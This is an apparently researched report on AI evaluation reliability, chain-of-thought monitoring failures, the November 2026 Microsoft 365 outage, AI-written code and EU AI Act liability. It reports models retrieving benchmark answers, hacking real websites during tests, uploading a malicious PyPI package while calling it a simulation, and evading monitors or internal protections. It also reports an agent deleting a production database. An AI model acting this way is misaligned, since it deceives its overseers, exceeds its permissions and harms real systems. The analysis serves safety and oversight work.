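| Limit | Runs that failed through infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance variation |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

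Tripling the memory limit prevented many crashes but had little effect on success, because most of the agents that crashed would have given a wrong answer anyway. Removing the limit prevented crashes in only another 1.6% of runs, yet the success rate rose by almost four percentage points. Even if all of those runs had succeeded, they would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents that could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

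In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, the result can depend on the memory limit. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works under a generous limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, and they can pass under either limit.

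A strict memory limit could reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 70 of 100 tasks with unlimited memory and model B solves 67. If eight of A's solutions and two of B's need more memory than the limit allows, A drops to 62 and B to 65. Either ranking could be useful to a customer whose machines have memory limits similar to those in the test, but neither shows which model is better in general.

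The experiment did not demonstrate such a reversal. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in several of its own models, though its size varied, and did not test other companies' models rigorously. The effect was also much smaller on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects. With five times the memory, scores on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points, and Anthropic did not report whether chance could explain the increase. It recommends being sceptical of leads of less than three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

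### Harnesses, hosts and open internet access

Scores vary between runs even when nobody changes anything. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems. A model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run a tester picked. The standard deviation was over 1.5 points even at temperature zero. At 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. A tester would need about 18 runs of each model to reduce the standard error of the difference to half a point.

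Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, has listed other causes of variation in test results. Some of the figures in its list are its own measurements, and others come from model companies.

| What changed | Model and benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15% |
| API format | MiniMax's model, tau-bench | 23 points |
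| API format | OpenAI's models, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3% |
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss, GPQA-Diamond | 74% to 80% |

The last difference, on GPQA-Diamond, may be chance, because the test has only 198 multiple-choice questions and the standard error at a score of 77% is about three points. The 23-point difference on tau-bench, where an agent talks to a customer simulated by a second language model, is too large to ignore, although MiniMax measured it while recommending its own API format. Changing the model that simulates the customer can also affect the score.

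Hosts added further differences, as they did for Kimi K2 and gpt-oss. Some returned errors when they were busy, and Epoch AI's comparison of hosts counted a question as wrong if the error persisted after several attempts. An overloaded server could therefore make a model look weaker than it was. The problem was worst for newly released models, which people most want to compare.

Time limits can have a similar effect, since a slowly served model gets less done before the test ends. Anthropic raised this problem in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* quotes. The model scored 92.1% when the company allowed four hours per task, about four times the usual limit, and used corrected versions of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, that score doesn't show how much the extra time helped.

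A coding agent's test score can depend on what the agent can look up. SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, uses public software projects, so the correct fix may be on the internet or in the project's saved history. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

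The model had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do so. If the restrictions affected only those tasks, it could solve about three-quarters of them without retrieving a fix. The restrictions may also have blocked documentation that any programmer would use. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If broken tasks couldn't be solved honestly, a score well above 70% would be a warning sign, but a task can also be broken because its tests accept wrong code.

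When a test environment is open to the internet, a model can harm real systems as well as get a misleading score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises Anthropic over 141,006 test runs in which models had unintended internet access. In three incidents, the models hacked real websites. Anthropic learned of this only from a later review, prompted by similar events at OpenAI.

### Two parts that pass and fail together

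Companies also use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most of these evaluations test either one component, usually the model, or the finished application. Testing one component misses how it affects the others, and testing the application may reveal a harmful result without showing what caused it.

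Suppose the retailer lets its chatbot pay refunds of up to £50 and requires staff to approve anything larger. One model turns each customer's request into tool calls. A second model, which the retailer rents from another company, checks each call and refers any refund above £50 to staff. The first model passes a test on 1,000 past requests because it always selects the right items and amounts. The second passes a test on 1,000 tool calls because it refers every refund above the limit.

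A customer then returns six scarves that cost £50 each. The first model makes a separate call for each scarf, and the second approves six refunds of exactly £50. The chatbot pays out £300 without human approval, although both models have done what the retailer tested them to do. The retailer meant the limit to apply to the whole order, but neither test covered that.

Neumann and Singh give three reasons why such failures are hard to find, and the example illustrates all of them. The system is non-modular, because its behaviour depends on how the parts combine. They borrow a comparison with soup, whose ingredients can't be picked out again as a salad's can. The system is also opaque, because the retailer can't see that the other company's model evaluates each call separately. Publishing that model's parameters would not necessarily help, since the software around it could remain hidden. Finally,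 the system is dynamic. The first model may have made one call per order until an update, in which case a test run before the update would no longer apply. An agent that chooses its own tools can create a new combination during a single task.

A test of the whole chatbot would find the fault only if it included an order with several items. The engineers could then fix it by instructing the first model to make one call per order, giving the checker the complete order, or having the payment software refuse more than £50 per order without approval. The last option seems safest because it works whatever the two models do.

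Neumann and Singh surveyed existing kinds of tests, drew on earlier research and used an invented example, but did no experiment. In the example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component adds recent messages about deadlines, another interprets them as a mental health crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report. The paper has no figures on how often such interactions cause harm or how often current tests miss them. Neumann and Singh also overstate their case when they call unintended failures "inevitable" in systems whose interactions no single organisation can observe, since they accept elsewhere that some components can stay separate and testable.

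Other work fills part of this gap. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, models were generally less safe in teams than alone. A safeguard can also fail without being faulty itself, as happened at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the classifiers could not have revealed this. Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse.

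### Scoring code that could read the model's reasoning

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy because it helps the company catch misbehaviour. Engineers also rely on it to investigate failed runs.

The method can fail if training has rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring program rewards the attempt, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose a model writes "I can't fix this, so I'll fake the test result" and then does so. If the scoring program can read that sentence, it may lower the reward. The model can then get a higher reward either by not cheating or by cheating without writing it down.

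A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can't distinguish a drop in cheating from a drop in how often the reasoning reveals it. If a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 runs and its reasoning reveals the cheating in 90 of them, the monitor finds 90 cases. If training halves the number revealed but leaves the cheating unchanged, the monitor finds 45, and the model appears to have improved.

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 confirming its practice of avoiding this kind of training (Anthropic, 2025). Four months later, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that a technical error had given scoring code access to the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science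 and mathematics problems. It had also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasoned, but thought it could have made the model better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. In one evaluation, the model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The error may not be the cause, since a more capable model might have improved anyway. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its math scores. This suggests the model was not hiding information in its choice of words, though it may still have left things out.

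The error did not overturn Anthropic's overall assessment, because the company already had little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning was complete. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research accepts this but considers the error a serious sign of weak controls. It points out that a separate, much smaller exposure of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6.

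Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random inputs to the scoring code would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contained reasoning, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood's other suggestion, which suits rare errors better, is to have a program change only the reasoning in many recorded episodes and check whether the score changes.

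OpenAI made a similar mistake, which it discovered using a new automated system. Graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its findings on the accidental grading of models' reasoning during training. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. In Redwood's hypothetical example, the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of these and received a lower score each time. That would be 15 of every million training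 episodes, which OpenAI's general measures could easily miss. In a very large training run, it might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood thought this unlikely, and also warned that reasoning can become unreliable in other ways, for example when a company trains a new model on an older model's output.

The problem at Anthropic continued after April. Webull reports that the company's August risk report put the exposure at at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls are meant to reduce it to below 0.1%.

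Written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model hides nothing. In an incident with no known link to the scoring error, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI during a security test. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was on the real internet. A monitor that trusted this reasoning could have treated a real attack as an exercise.

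### What a safety claim has to specify

The retailer needs a more specific claim than "the model is safe". It might be that between 1 and 3 December 2026, one version of the refund chatbot handled 3,000 test conversations and never paid more than £50 on an order without approval. The record behind the claim should identify both models, their hosts, the harness, the prompts and the tools each model could use. It should also give the memory and time limits, how much internet access was allowed, and how the grader established that no money had left the account. If the claim relies on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the retailer would also need to know whether that reasoning was ever scored during training.

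The number of tests also matters. With no failures in 3,000 independent conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day, that could mean about ten unapproved payments each day. The estimate also assumes that real customers behave like the test customers, but people trying to cheat the shop will behave differently.

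Testing every configuration would be very expensive. Six memory settings, four hosts and three harnesses make 72 combinations. Running 500 tasks 18 times on each would take 648,000 agent runs. At an assumed price of one dollar per run, that is $648,000 for one model, and an update could make the results out of date. Because of the cost, Epoch AI averaged only four runs in its comparison of hosts, instead of the usual 8 to 32.

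The objection is right about exhaustive testing, but a claim about one configuration needs far fewer tests. The retailer can test the configuration it intends to use and repeat a smaller set of tests whenever a part changes. Anthropic recommends choosing the guaranteed amount of memory and the hard limit so that scores at the two differ only by chance, which avoids testing every value in between. Neumann and Singh call for ways to trace data across components, but they don't say how many combinations an auditor should test. They also note that publishing details such as safety prompts could help attackers, so the retailer may have to share some of the record only with its auditor.

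A model company can reserve machines for its own tests, but its customers usually can't. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of API traffic, though they did not measure the effect formally. A change to the serving software can also invalidate the retailer's test results without warning, whereas a £50 limit in the payment software would still work.

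## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 and the dispute over AI-written software

Ordinary software can also pass its tests despite a defect because the test machines differ from the live ones. In July 2026, Microsoft load-tested a fix for some of its servers on hardware less powerful than the live machines and missed a defect. On 12 and 13 November, the defect cut off much of Microsoft 365, the company's email and office software, for almost 24 hours. Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause. The outage still started an argument about AI-written software, because a small change had passed its tests, run for months without a noticeable problem and then disrupted work around the world.

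### How one defect disabled most of the servers

Connections to email and many other Microsoft 365 services pass through gateway servers. The July fix changed Windows on these servers only. Under heavy load, it made tasks inside Windows compete for the same lock, which lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that this competition used up a server's processing power and memory, and that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests had focused on machines with fewer cores.

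Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect needed three conditions to occur together: some gateway capacity was out of service, Teams traffic had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online (the email service) uses, and North American demand was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers should have coped with these conditions. Microsoft's preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated fault the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

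| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Microsoft installs the faulty fix |
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves to the Exchange Online gateways |
| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins |
| Within two hours | More than 80% of the gateway servers stop responding |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers start installing a repair |
| 13 November, 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide |
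| 13 November, 16:10 | The effects on customers end |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent its connections to servers that still worked. This is the right response to a fault in one machine, but here the working servers had the same defect, and the extra load made them stop responding too. Suppose 100 servers normally share the load equally. With 14 out of service, each of the other 86 carries 16% more than usual. If 20 of those stop responding, the remaining 66 each carry 52% more than usual. Once 80 have stopped, the last 20 would each carry five times their normal load, before counting the traffic from Teams.

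Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the barriers between regions failed to contain the problem and that Exchange Online could not switch to another gateway "for scale reasons". Although the outage looks much like a normal accident, it probably doesn't meet Perrow's strict standard for one, because a load test on the newer machines might well have found the defect.

### Why engineers could not simply undo the change

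Engineers usually respond to a sudden failure by undoing the latest change. They can reinstall the previous version, halt a gradual release before it reaches everyone, or turn off the new code with a switch built into the program. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that these methods could not quickly revert a defect that was several months old. Lamanna gave no more detail, but a gradual release can't be halted once it has finished, and going back to July's version of a program may remove everything engineers have added since. Engineers also have less reason to suspect a change that has worked for three months.

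They instead wrote an update that reverted the affected Windows code, and began installing it 15 hours after the outage started. Restarting servers had not been enough, because waiting connections overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back. Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed for such a widespread failure, so the engineers restored the servers in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

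Microsoft's official figure for the outage's length was 23 hours and 50 minutes, but Redmond's own organisation began receiving email again after nearly 18 hours (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*). 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* explains that the severity varied by region, time and method of connection. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, so the full outage equalled about 33 months of downtime at that rate.

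### Copilot and the security tools

The outage, which came from the gateways, also affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Office Watch reports that Copilot and the other affected services had trouble mostly in the parts that rely on Exchange Online. Copilot needs access to an employee's mailbox to summarise the morning's email, so during the outage it could have been unable to do this even if its underlying model had passed every evaluation.

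Some of the tools that protect users failed at the same time. WinFuture's *Microsoft-Ausfall* (2026) reports that Microsoft's email security software was slow to remove malicious messages because it could not get current information about threats. The service that checks links also had problems, and some organisations' policies let users skip the check. Administrators had trouble deleting messages from quarantine. A company that monitors its AI agents through the same gateway the agents use could likewise lose the ability to monitor them just when they start behaving unusually.

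By the end of 2026, Microsoft plans to limit how far Teams traffic can move between regions, and by the end of March 2027 it plans to give different services separate gateway capacity. This will loosen the coupling between services, as Dulac and colleagues recommended for hazardous systems. It will probably cost more, because services that share servers can use each other's spare capacity.

According to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, Microsoft stated on 13 November that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". In the same statement, Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade, but it replaced that explanation two days later, so it was still working out the cause when it ruled out AI. The later explanation, a faulty Windows fix and ordinary traffic management, nevertheless gives no reason to doubt the denial about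 AI. The statement doesn't specify whether the programmers who wrote the fix used an AI assistant.

### Too much code, borrowed code or too few people

Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, accepts that AI did not cause the outage but treats it as a warning. Woodruff argues that if people can't fully understand systems they built by older methods, they will do worse when AI adds code faster than anyone can read it. A team of eight has a fixed number of hours for review. If each member produces three times as much code, review either takes up most of the working week or becomes a formality, and Woodruff thinks most teams let it become a formality without deciding to. Companies also measure features shipped and tickets closed, so reviewers aren't rewarded for sending back changes they can't explain.

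In support, Woodruff cites a list of 63 major outages at four cloud companies since 2020, most of which began with a change. Nineteen were in 2026, up from an average of about seven a year. The rise is steep, but the list doesn't show how many of the changes involved AI, and such lists often cover recent events more fully. The Microsoft outage also supports only part of the argument. It shows that a harmful change can go unnoticed for months, but even a careful reader of the code might easily have missed a lock that jams only under heavy load on certain machines. Microsoft could have written half as much code and still had this outage, but a better load test would probably have prevented it.

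*Software is breaking down at a systemic level* (Breck-McKye, 2026) calls AI both a cause and a symptom of a wider problem. Breck-McKye argues that about ten years ago, companies began renting computers from cloud services and building programs from free libraries written by strangers. They needed fewer specialists, and the people who understood the details lost the influence to raise an alarm. The LiteLLM attack in March fits this account well, but the Microsoft outage fits less well because Microsoft runs its own cloud and the defect was in its own Windows code. Breck-McKye wrote before the preliminary report came out and relied on an early report of a network configuration failure.

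Breck-McKye also cites a set of bugs in PHP, a programming language used on much of the web, that researchers found with the help of AI in October 2026. The bugs were more than a decade old, so they date from before or around the start of the change that Breck-McKye blames. The essay makes a good case that programmers now depend on more code they don't know, but it has no figures comparing today's failures with those of 12 years ago.

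In *Why is Everything Breaking?*, Hanna and Muldowney say they think the outages have more to do with technical debt, shortcuts that save time now but make software harder to maintain later. In their view, companies that adopt AI reward fast output, cut staff and lose people who knew how the older systems worked. Those systems can then fail even without any new AI-written code. Their main evidence is a case study with a union of technology workers at the *New York Times*, who described managers putting speed ahead of review, testing and documentation.

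This is plausible but hard to check against the Microsoft outage, because a company might test on the wrong hardware whether or not it was short of experienced staff. Hanna and Muldowney also doubted that private companies would publish a postmortem, but Microsoft had released a 15-page final report 11 days earlier. They have better grounds for suspecting that outsiders may never learn whether AI-written code caused a particular failure. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to know which changes AI had written, who had reviewed them and how many people still understood the code.

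### Studies of AI-assisted code

Woodruff cites three studies that link AI-assisted programming to less reliable software. All come from organisations with a commercial interest in the subject.

| Study | Sponsor | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, 2025 | Google, which sells AI coding tools | Survey of software professionals | AI adoption goes with higher output and less stable releases |
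| Faros AI | A seller of software for measuring engineering work | About 22,000 developers | On high-adoption teams, incidents per pull request rose 242.7% and median review time about fivefold |
| CodeRabbit | A seller of automated code review | 470 open-source pull requests | An average of 10.83 issues in AI-generated pull requests and 6.45 in human ones |

DORA's result is credible partly because it is awkward for Google, but it is a correlation. Teams under pressure to ship quickly may both adopt more AI and have more failures. The survey is from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

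The Faros AI figure is much larger. A team that used to have 10 incidents per 1,000 pull requests would now have about 34. But Woodruff also notes that AI-written pull requests are often several times as long as human ones. If the typical pull request had tripled in length, incidents per line would have risen by only about 14%. CodeRabbit's 68% difference in issues would also disappear when measured per line if the AI-generated pull requests were 68% longer. Customers suffer from every incident, however, so a company that ships far more code at the same error rate per line still gives them a less reliable product.

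The Claude Code team's figures, by contrast, show that its engineers reversed a smaller share of changes as output grew. But the team builds the tool it uses and has an unusual amount of automated review, so its experience may not be typical. Together, the studies suggest that AI-assisted programming has often coincided with more failures, but they don't establish how many of those failures AI caused.

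The evidence from individual outages is weaker. According to Woodruff, the *Financial Times* linked outages at Amazon's shops in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes, and Amazon then issued a correction denying that AI-written code had caused any of them. Amazon knows its own systems best but has a stake in the answer. Both statements could be true, because an engineer who follows an AI assistant's bad advice makes an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. Woodruff concedes that no outage can yet be traced to AI-written code.

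### Rewrites too large to read

Two large projects in 2026 suggest that people don't always have to read the code. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted the original's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer led most of that work with a team's support.

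Woodruff does not count ten minutes spent on a 300-line pull request as a review. Even at that pace, reading a 535,000-line program would take nearly 300 hours, and there are only 264 hours in 11 days. One supervisor therefore could not have read every line in that time.

A rewrite has an advantage over most programming because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Suppose the clothing retailer wants to move its refund software to another programming language. Its engineers can run 10,000 past returns through both versions and have a third program list every case in which the refunds differ. The agent corrects the new version and repeats the comparison as often as necessary. The engineers then only have to examine the differences that remain, and they may decide that the old program was wrong in some of those cases.

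*From Vibes to Outages* (Kalache, 2025) finds that AI-written tests can repeat the faulty logic of the code they check. The comparison also avoids this weakness. If a retailer counts the 30 days for a return from delivery, but a model writes both the code and the tests to count from the day of purchase, every test will pass. The old refund software would expose the mistake, because its answers don't depend on the model's reading of the rule.

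These projects are good evidence against the view that all code needs line-by-line human review, but they are weaker evidence about new features, which have no earlier program to compare against. A comparison also covers only the conditions in which engineers run it. Microsoft's gateway servers worked for more than three months with the defect in place, so checking their output at ordinary load would have found nothing wrong. To find a fault like that, the retailer would have to run its old and new software at Christmas levels of traffic on its production machines.

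### Agents that repair live systems

AI can also look after running software. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) summarises Boris Tane's proposal that AI agents respond first when a live system fails. An agent would investigate each alert, fix what it could and call an engineer only for new problems, with the evidence already gathered. Tane has founded a company based on this idea. Google's *AI in SRE* describes Google's work on autonomous agents for complex on-call duties.

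Hochstein expects such agents to fix many incidents. A control system must be complex to handle many different failures, and agents are complex enough to try. But that complexity also makes their behaviour harder to predict. Hochstein fears that an agent will meet a problem it can't solve and, without calling anyone, try repairs that make things worse. Engineers would join late and have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and how the two interact. They might even have to work against the agent while it keeps attempting repairs.

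Hochstein has no example of an agent doing this during an outage. The closest evidence is a talk by OpenAI about agents that used previously unknown security flaws to get around internal protections so they could finish their work. This shows that agents can act in ways their operators didn't expect, though not that they will make outages worse.

Microsoft's outage supports the point that an attempted repair can spread a failure, since its automatic rerouting did this without needing AI. An AI agent might have done better by noticing that servers failed soon after receiving extra traffic and stopping the rerouting. But it might instead have kept restarting the servers while waiting connections overwhelmed them.

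Agents could still be worth using even if Hochstein is right. Suppose the retailer has 200 incidents a year, and people take an hour to fix each one while agents take 15 minutes. Agents would save 150 hours of disruption. If they also turned one five-hour outage into a 24-hour one, they would still save 131 hours. But if that outage fell on the weekend of the coat sale, it could cost the retailer more than all the other incidents combined. PagerDuty, which sells software for managing incidents, similarly expects AI code review to be better on average but worse in the rare cases that cause incidents.

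The damage an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. Woodruff describes an agent that deleted a start-up's production database and every volume backup in April 2026 with a single API call, which took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. A credential that could not delete backups would have helped, unlike a review of the start-up's code. The retailer could let an agent restart a server or move traffic a limited number of times, and require a person's approval for any action that can't be reversed.

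That person would need to know the system well. Kalache, whose employer Rootly sells incident-management software, argues that developers are becoming less familiar with their own code as AI writes more of it. Great Circle (2026) extends the concern to operations, arguing that an engineer who fixed a service last week may notice when something about it looks odd, but one who left the repair to an agent probably won't. InfoQ (2026) calls the result the "Leftover Principle", in which automation handles the routine problems and people must solve the hardest ones with less practice.

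If agents handled 95% of the retailer's 200 incidents per year, a team of eight engineers would share the other ten, or little more than one each. Without agents, each engineer would handle 25, most of them easy enough to learn from.

Loss of skill matters less when automation is very reliable. InfoQ also reports a conference speaker's comparison with compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions for the chip. Few programmers can still write those instructions by hand, but this rarely causes trouble because compilers seldom fail. The compiler bug in Claude's servers was a serious exception. Agents are much less predictable than compilers, so for now it seems sensible to keep people in practice. The warnings about lost skills come partly from companies that sell training or incident software, and they are based more on argument than on measurement, but the precaution takes little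 effort. If the agents passed every tenth routine incident to the retailer's engineers, each engineer would handle between three and four incidents a year instead of one.

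## Who is responsible in law: European rules for AI supply chains

Engineers can repair their own company's software, but they can do little about a fault in a model that another company runs. In the European Union, two laws largely determine who must find and correct such a fault and who must pay for any harm. The AI Act sets duties for companies that make and use AI. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation when a defective product, including software, harms them.

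### How far each company can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. One of the paper's examples is exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition for universities. If the software wrongly flags a student, the student complains to the university, which can ask the software firm but has no contact with the Amazon engineers who could explain the mistake. Amazon may also know little about how universities use its service.

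The companies in the chain can also differ from one request to the next. For example, a camera system might send a picture to a second company only when it detects a face. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the same idea to system prompts. Each company in a chain can add its own standing instructions to the model and see only those, so it's possible that nobody has read the whole prompt behind an answer.

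A company may lack knowledge of a fault, the power to correct it, or any legal duty to act. While Anthropic's servers were giving bad answers in 2025, a retailer renting Claude did not know about the fault and could not correct it. The retailer could learn about the fault from the postmortem, but it still had no access to the servers. A model company may know that its new version refuses more requests and be able to reverse the change, yet have no duty to warn its customers. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers' standard contracts typically reserve the right to change or withdraw a service and disclaim liability for what happens through its use. Better documentation would help companies learn about faults, but it would not give the retailer control or create a legal duty to act.

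Cobbe and colleagues doubted that the draft AI Act could work through risk assessments, because a good assessment requires knowing both how a model was made and how people use it, and often no company knows both. They also objected that the draft could make a customer responsible for training and testing it had never done, while the company that did that work avoided responsibility. The final Act and its 2026 amendments address part of this criticism.

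### What each company owes under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as Claude or Kimi K2, can do many kinds of task. A system is a product that people use, such as the retailer's chatbot, and may contain several models. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model or system and releases it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

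Most duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. The retailer's support chatbot is not high-risk, so its provider mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

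| Role | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document training and testing, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep technical documents, design for human oversight, check that the system meets the rules before release, monitor it afterwards | 2 December 2027 |
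| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, check the input data, keep logs, suspend use if risks emerge | 2 December 2027 |

The later date of 2 August 2028 applies to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce risks to society as a whole, and report serious incidents.

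Article 53 sets out what a model's provider must tell the companies that build on it. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, the uses the provider accepts, the length of input the model can handle, the software it needs and the type of data used in training. The provider must keep this information up to date but may withhold trade secrets. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that such information is generic. A provider can describe known biases in its training data, but probably can't predict how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. This information, like a bill of materials, would not have revealed the 2025 server faults.

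Article 25 of the AI Act requires a company that makes a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply with the Act. For example, a recruitment firm could use this agreement to get advance notice of model changes. The amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty. But the Act doesn't set the exact terms of the agreement, so a small firm may still have to accept whatever a large supplier considers necessary.

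### When a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another AI system for a high-risk purpose. If a retailer used its support chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, it would become the provider of a recruitment system. It would then need technical documents that only the chatbot's original provider could supply.

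Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider in such cases must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and ways it can fail, and give access for testing. The provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. It is reasonable not to make a company assist with a use it has ruled out, but this exception lets a cautious provider avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms. A customer who overlooks that sentence and turns the system into a high-risk one takes on all of a provider's duties without the original provider's help.

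A different test applies to companies that modify a general-purpose model itself, for example by training it further on their own data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

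If a recruitment firm further trained a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of job applications, the training would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the model's original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 500,000 times what the firm used. Almost no ordinary customer will reach the threshold, and one that did would have to document only its own modification.

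This spares small firms much paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, because a short round of training can remove its safeguards or bias it against some applicants. The recruitment firm would still be responsible for its finished system because that system is high-risk, but a firm with a low-risk product might have few duties under either test.

### Older systems and divided enforcement

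High-risk systems already on the market by the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a recruitment tool released in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The amended text does not settle whether replacing the model behind an otherwise unchanged tool counts as a significant change. If it does, a model company that replaces its model could bring its customers' products under the Act without asking them. If it doesn't, a tool could have an entirely new model and still keep its exemption. For a tool that relies on the model for nearly all its decisions, treating the replacement as a significant change seems more sensible, but the tool's maker would need to know about it in time to comply.

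Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems built by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. When the model comes from an unrelated company, national authorities usually supervise the system while the Commission supervises the model.

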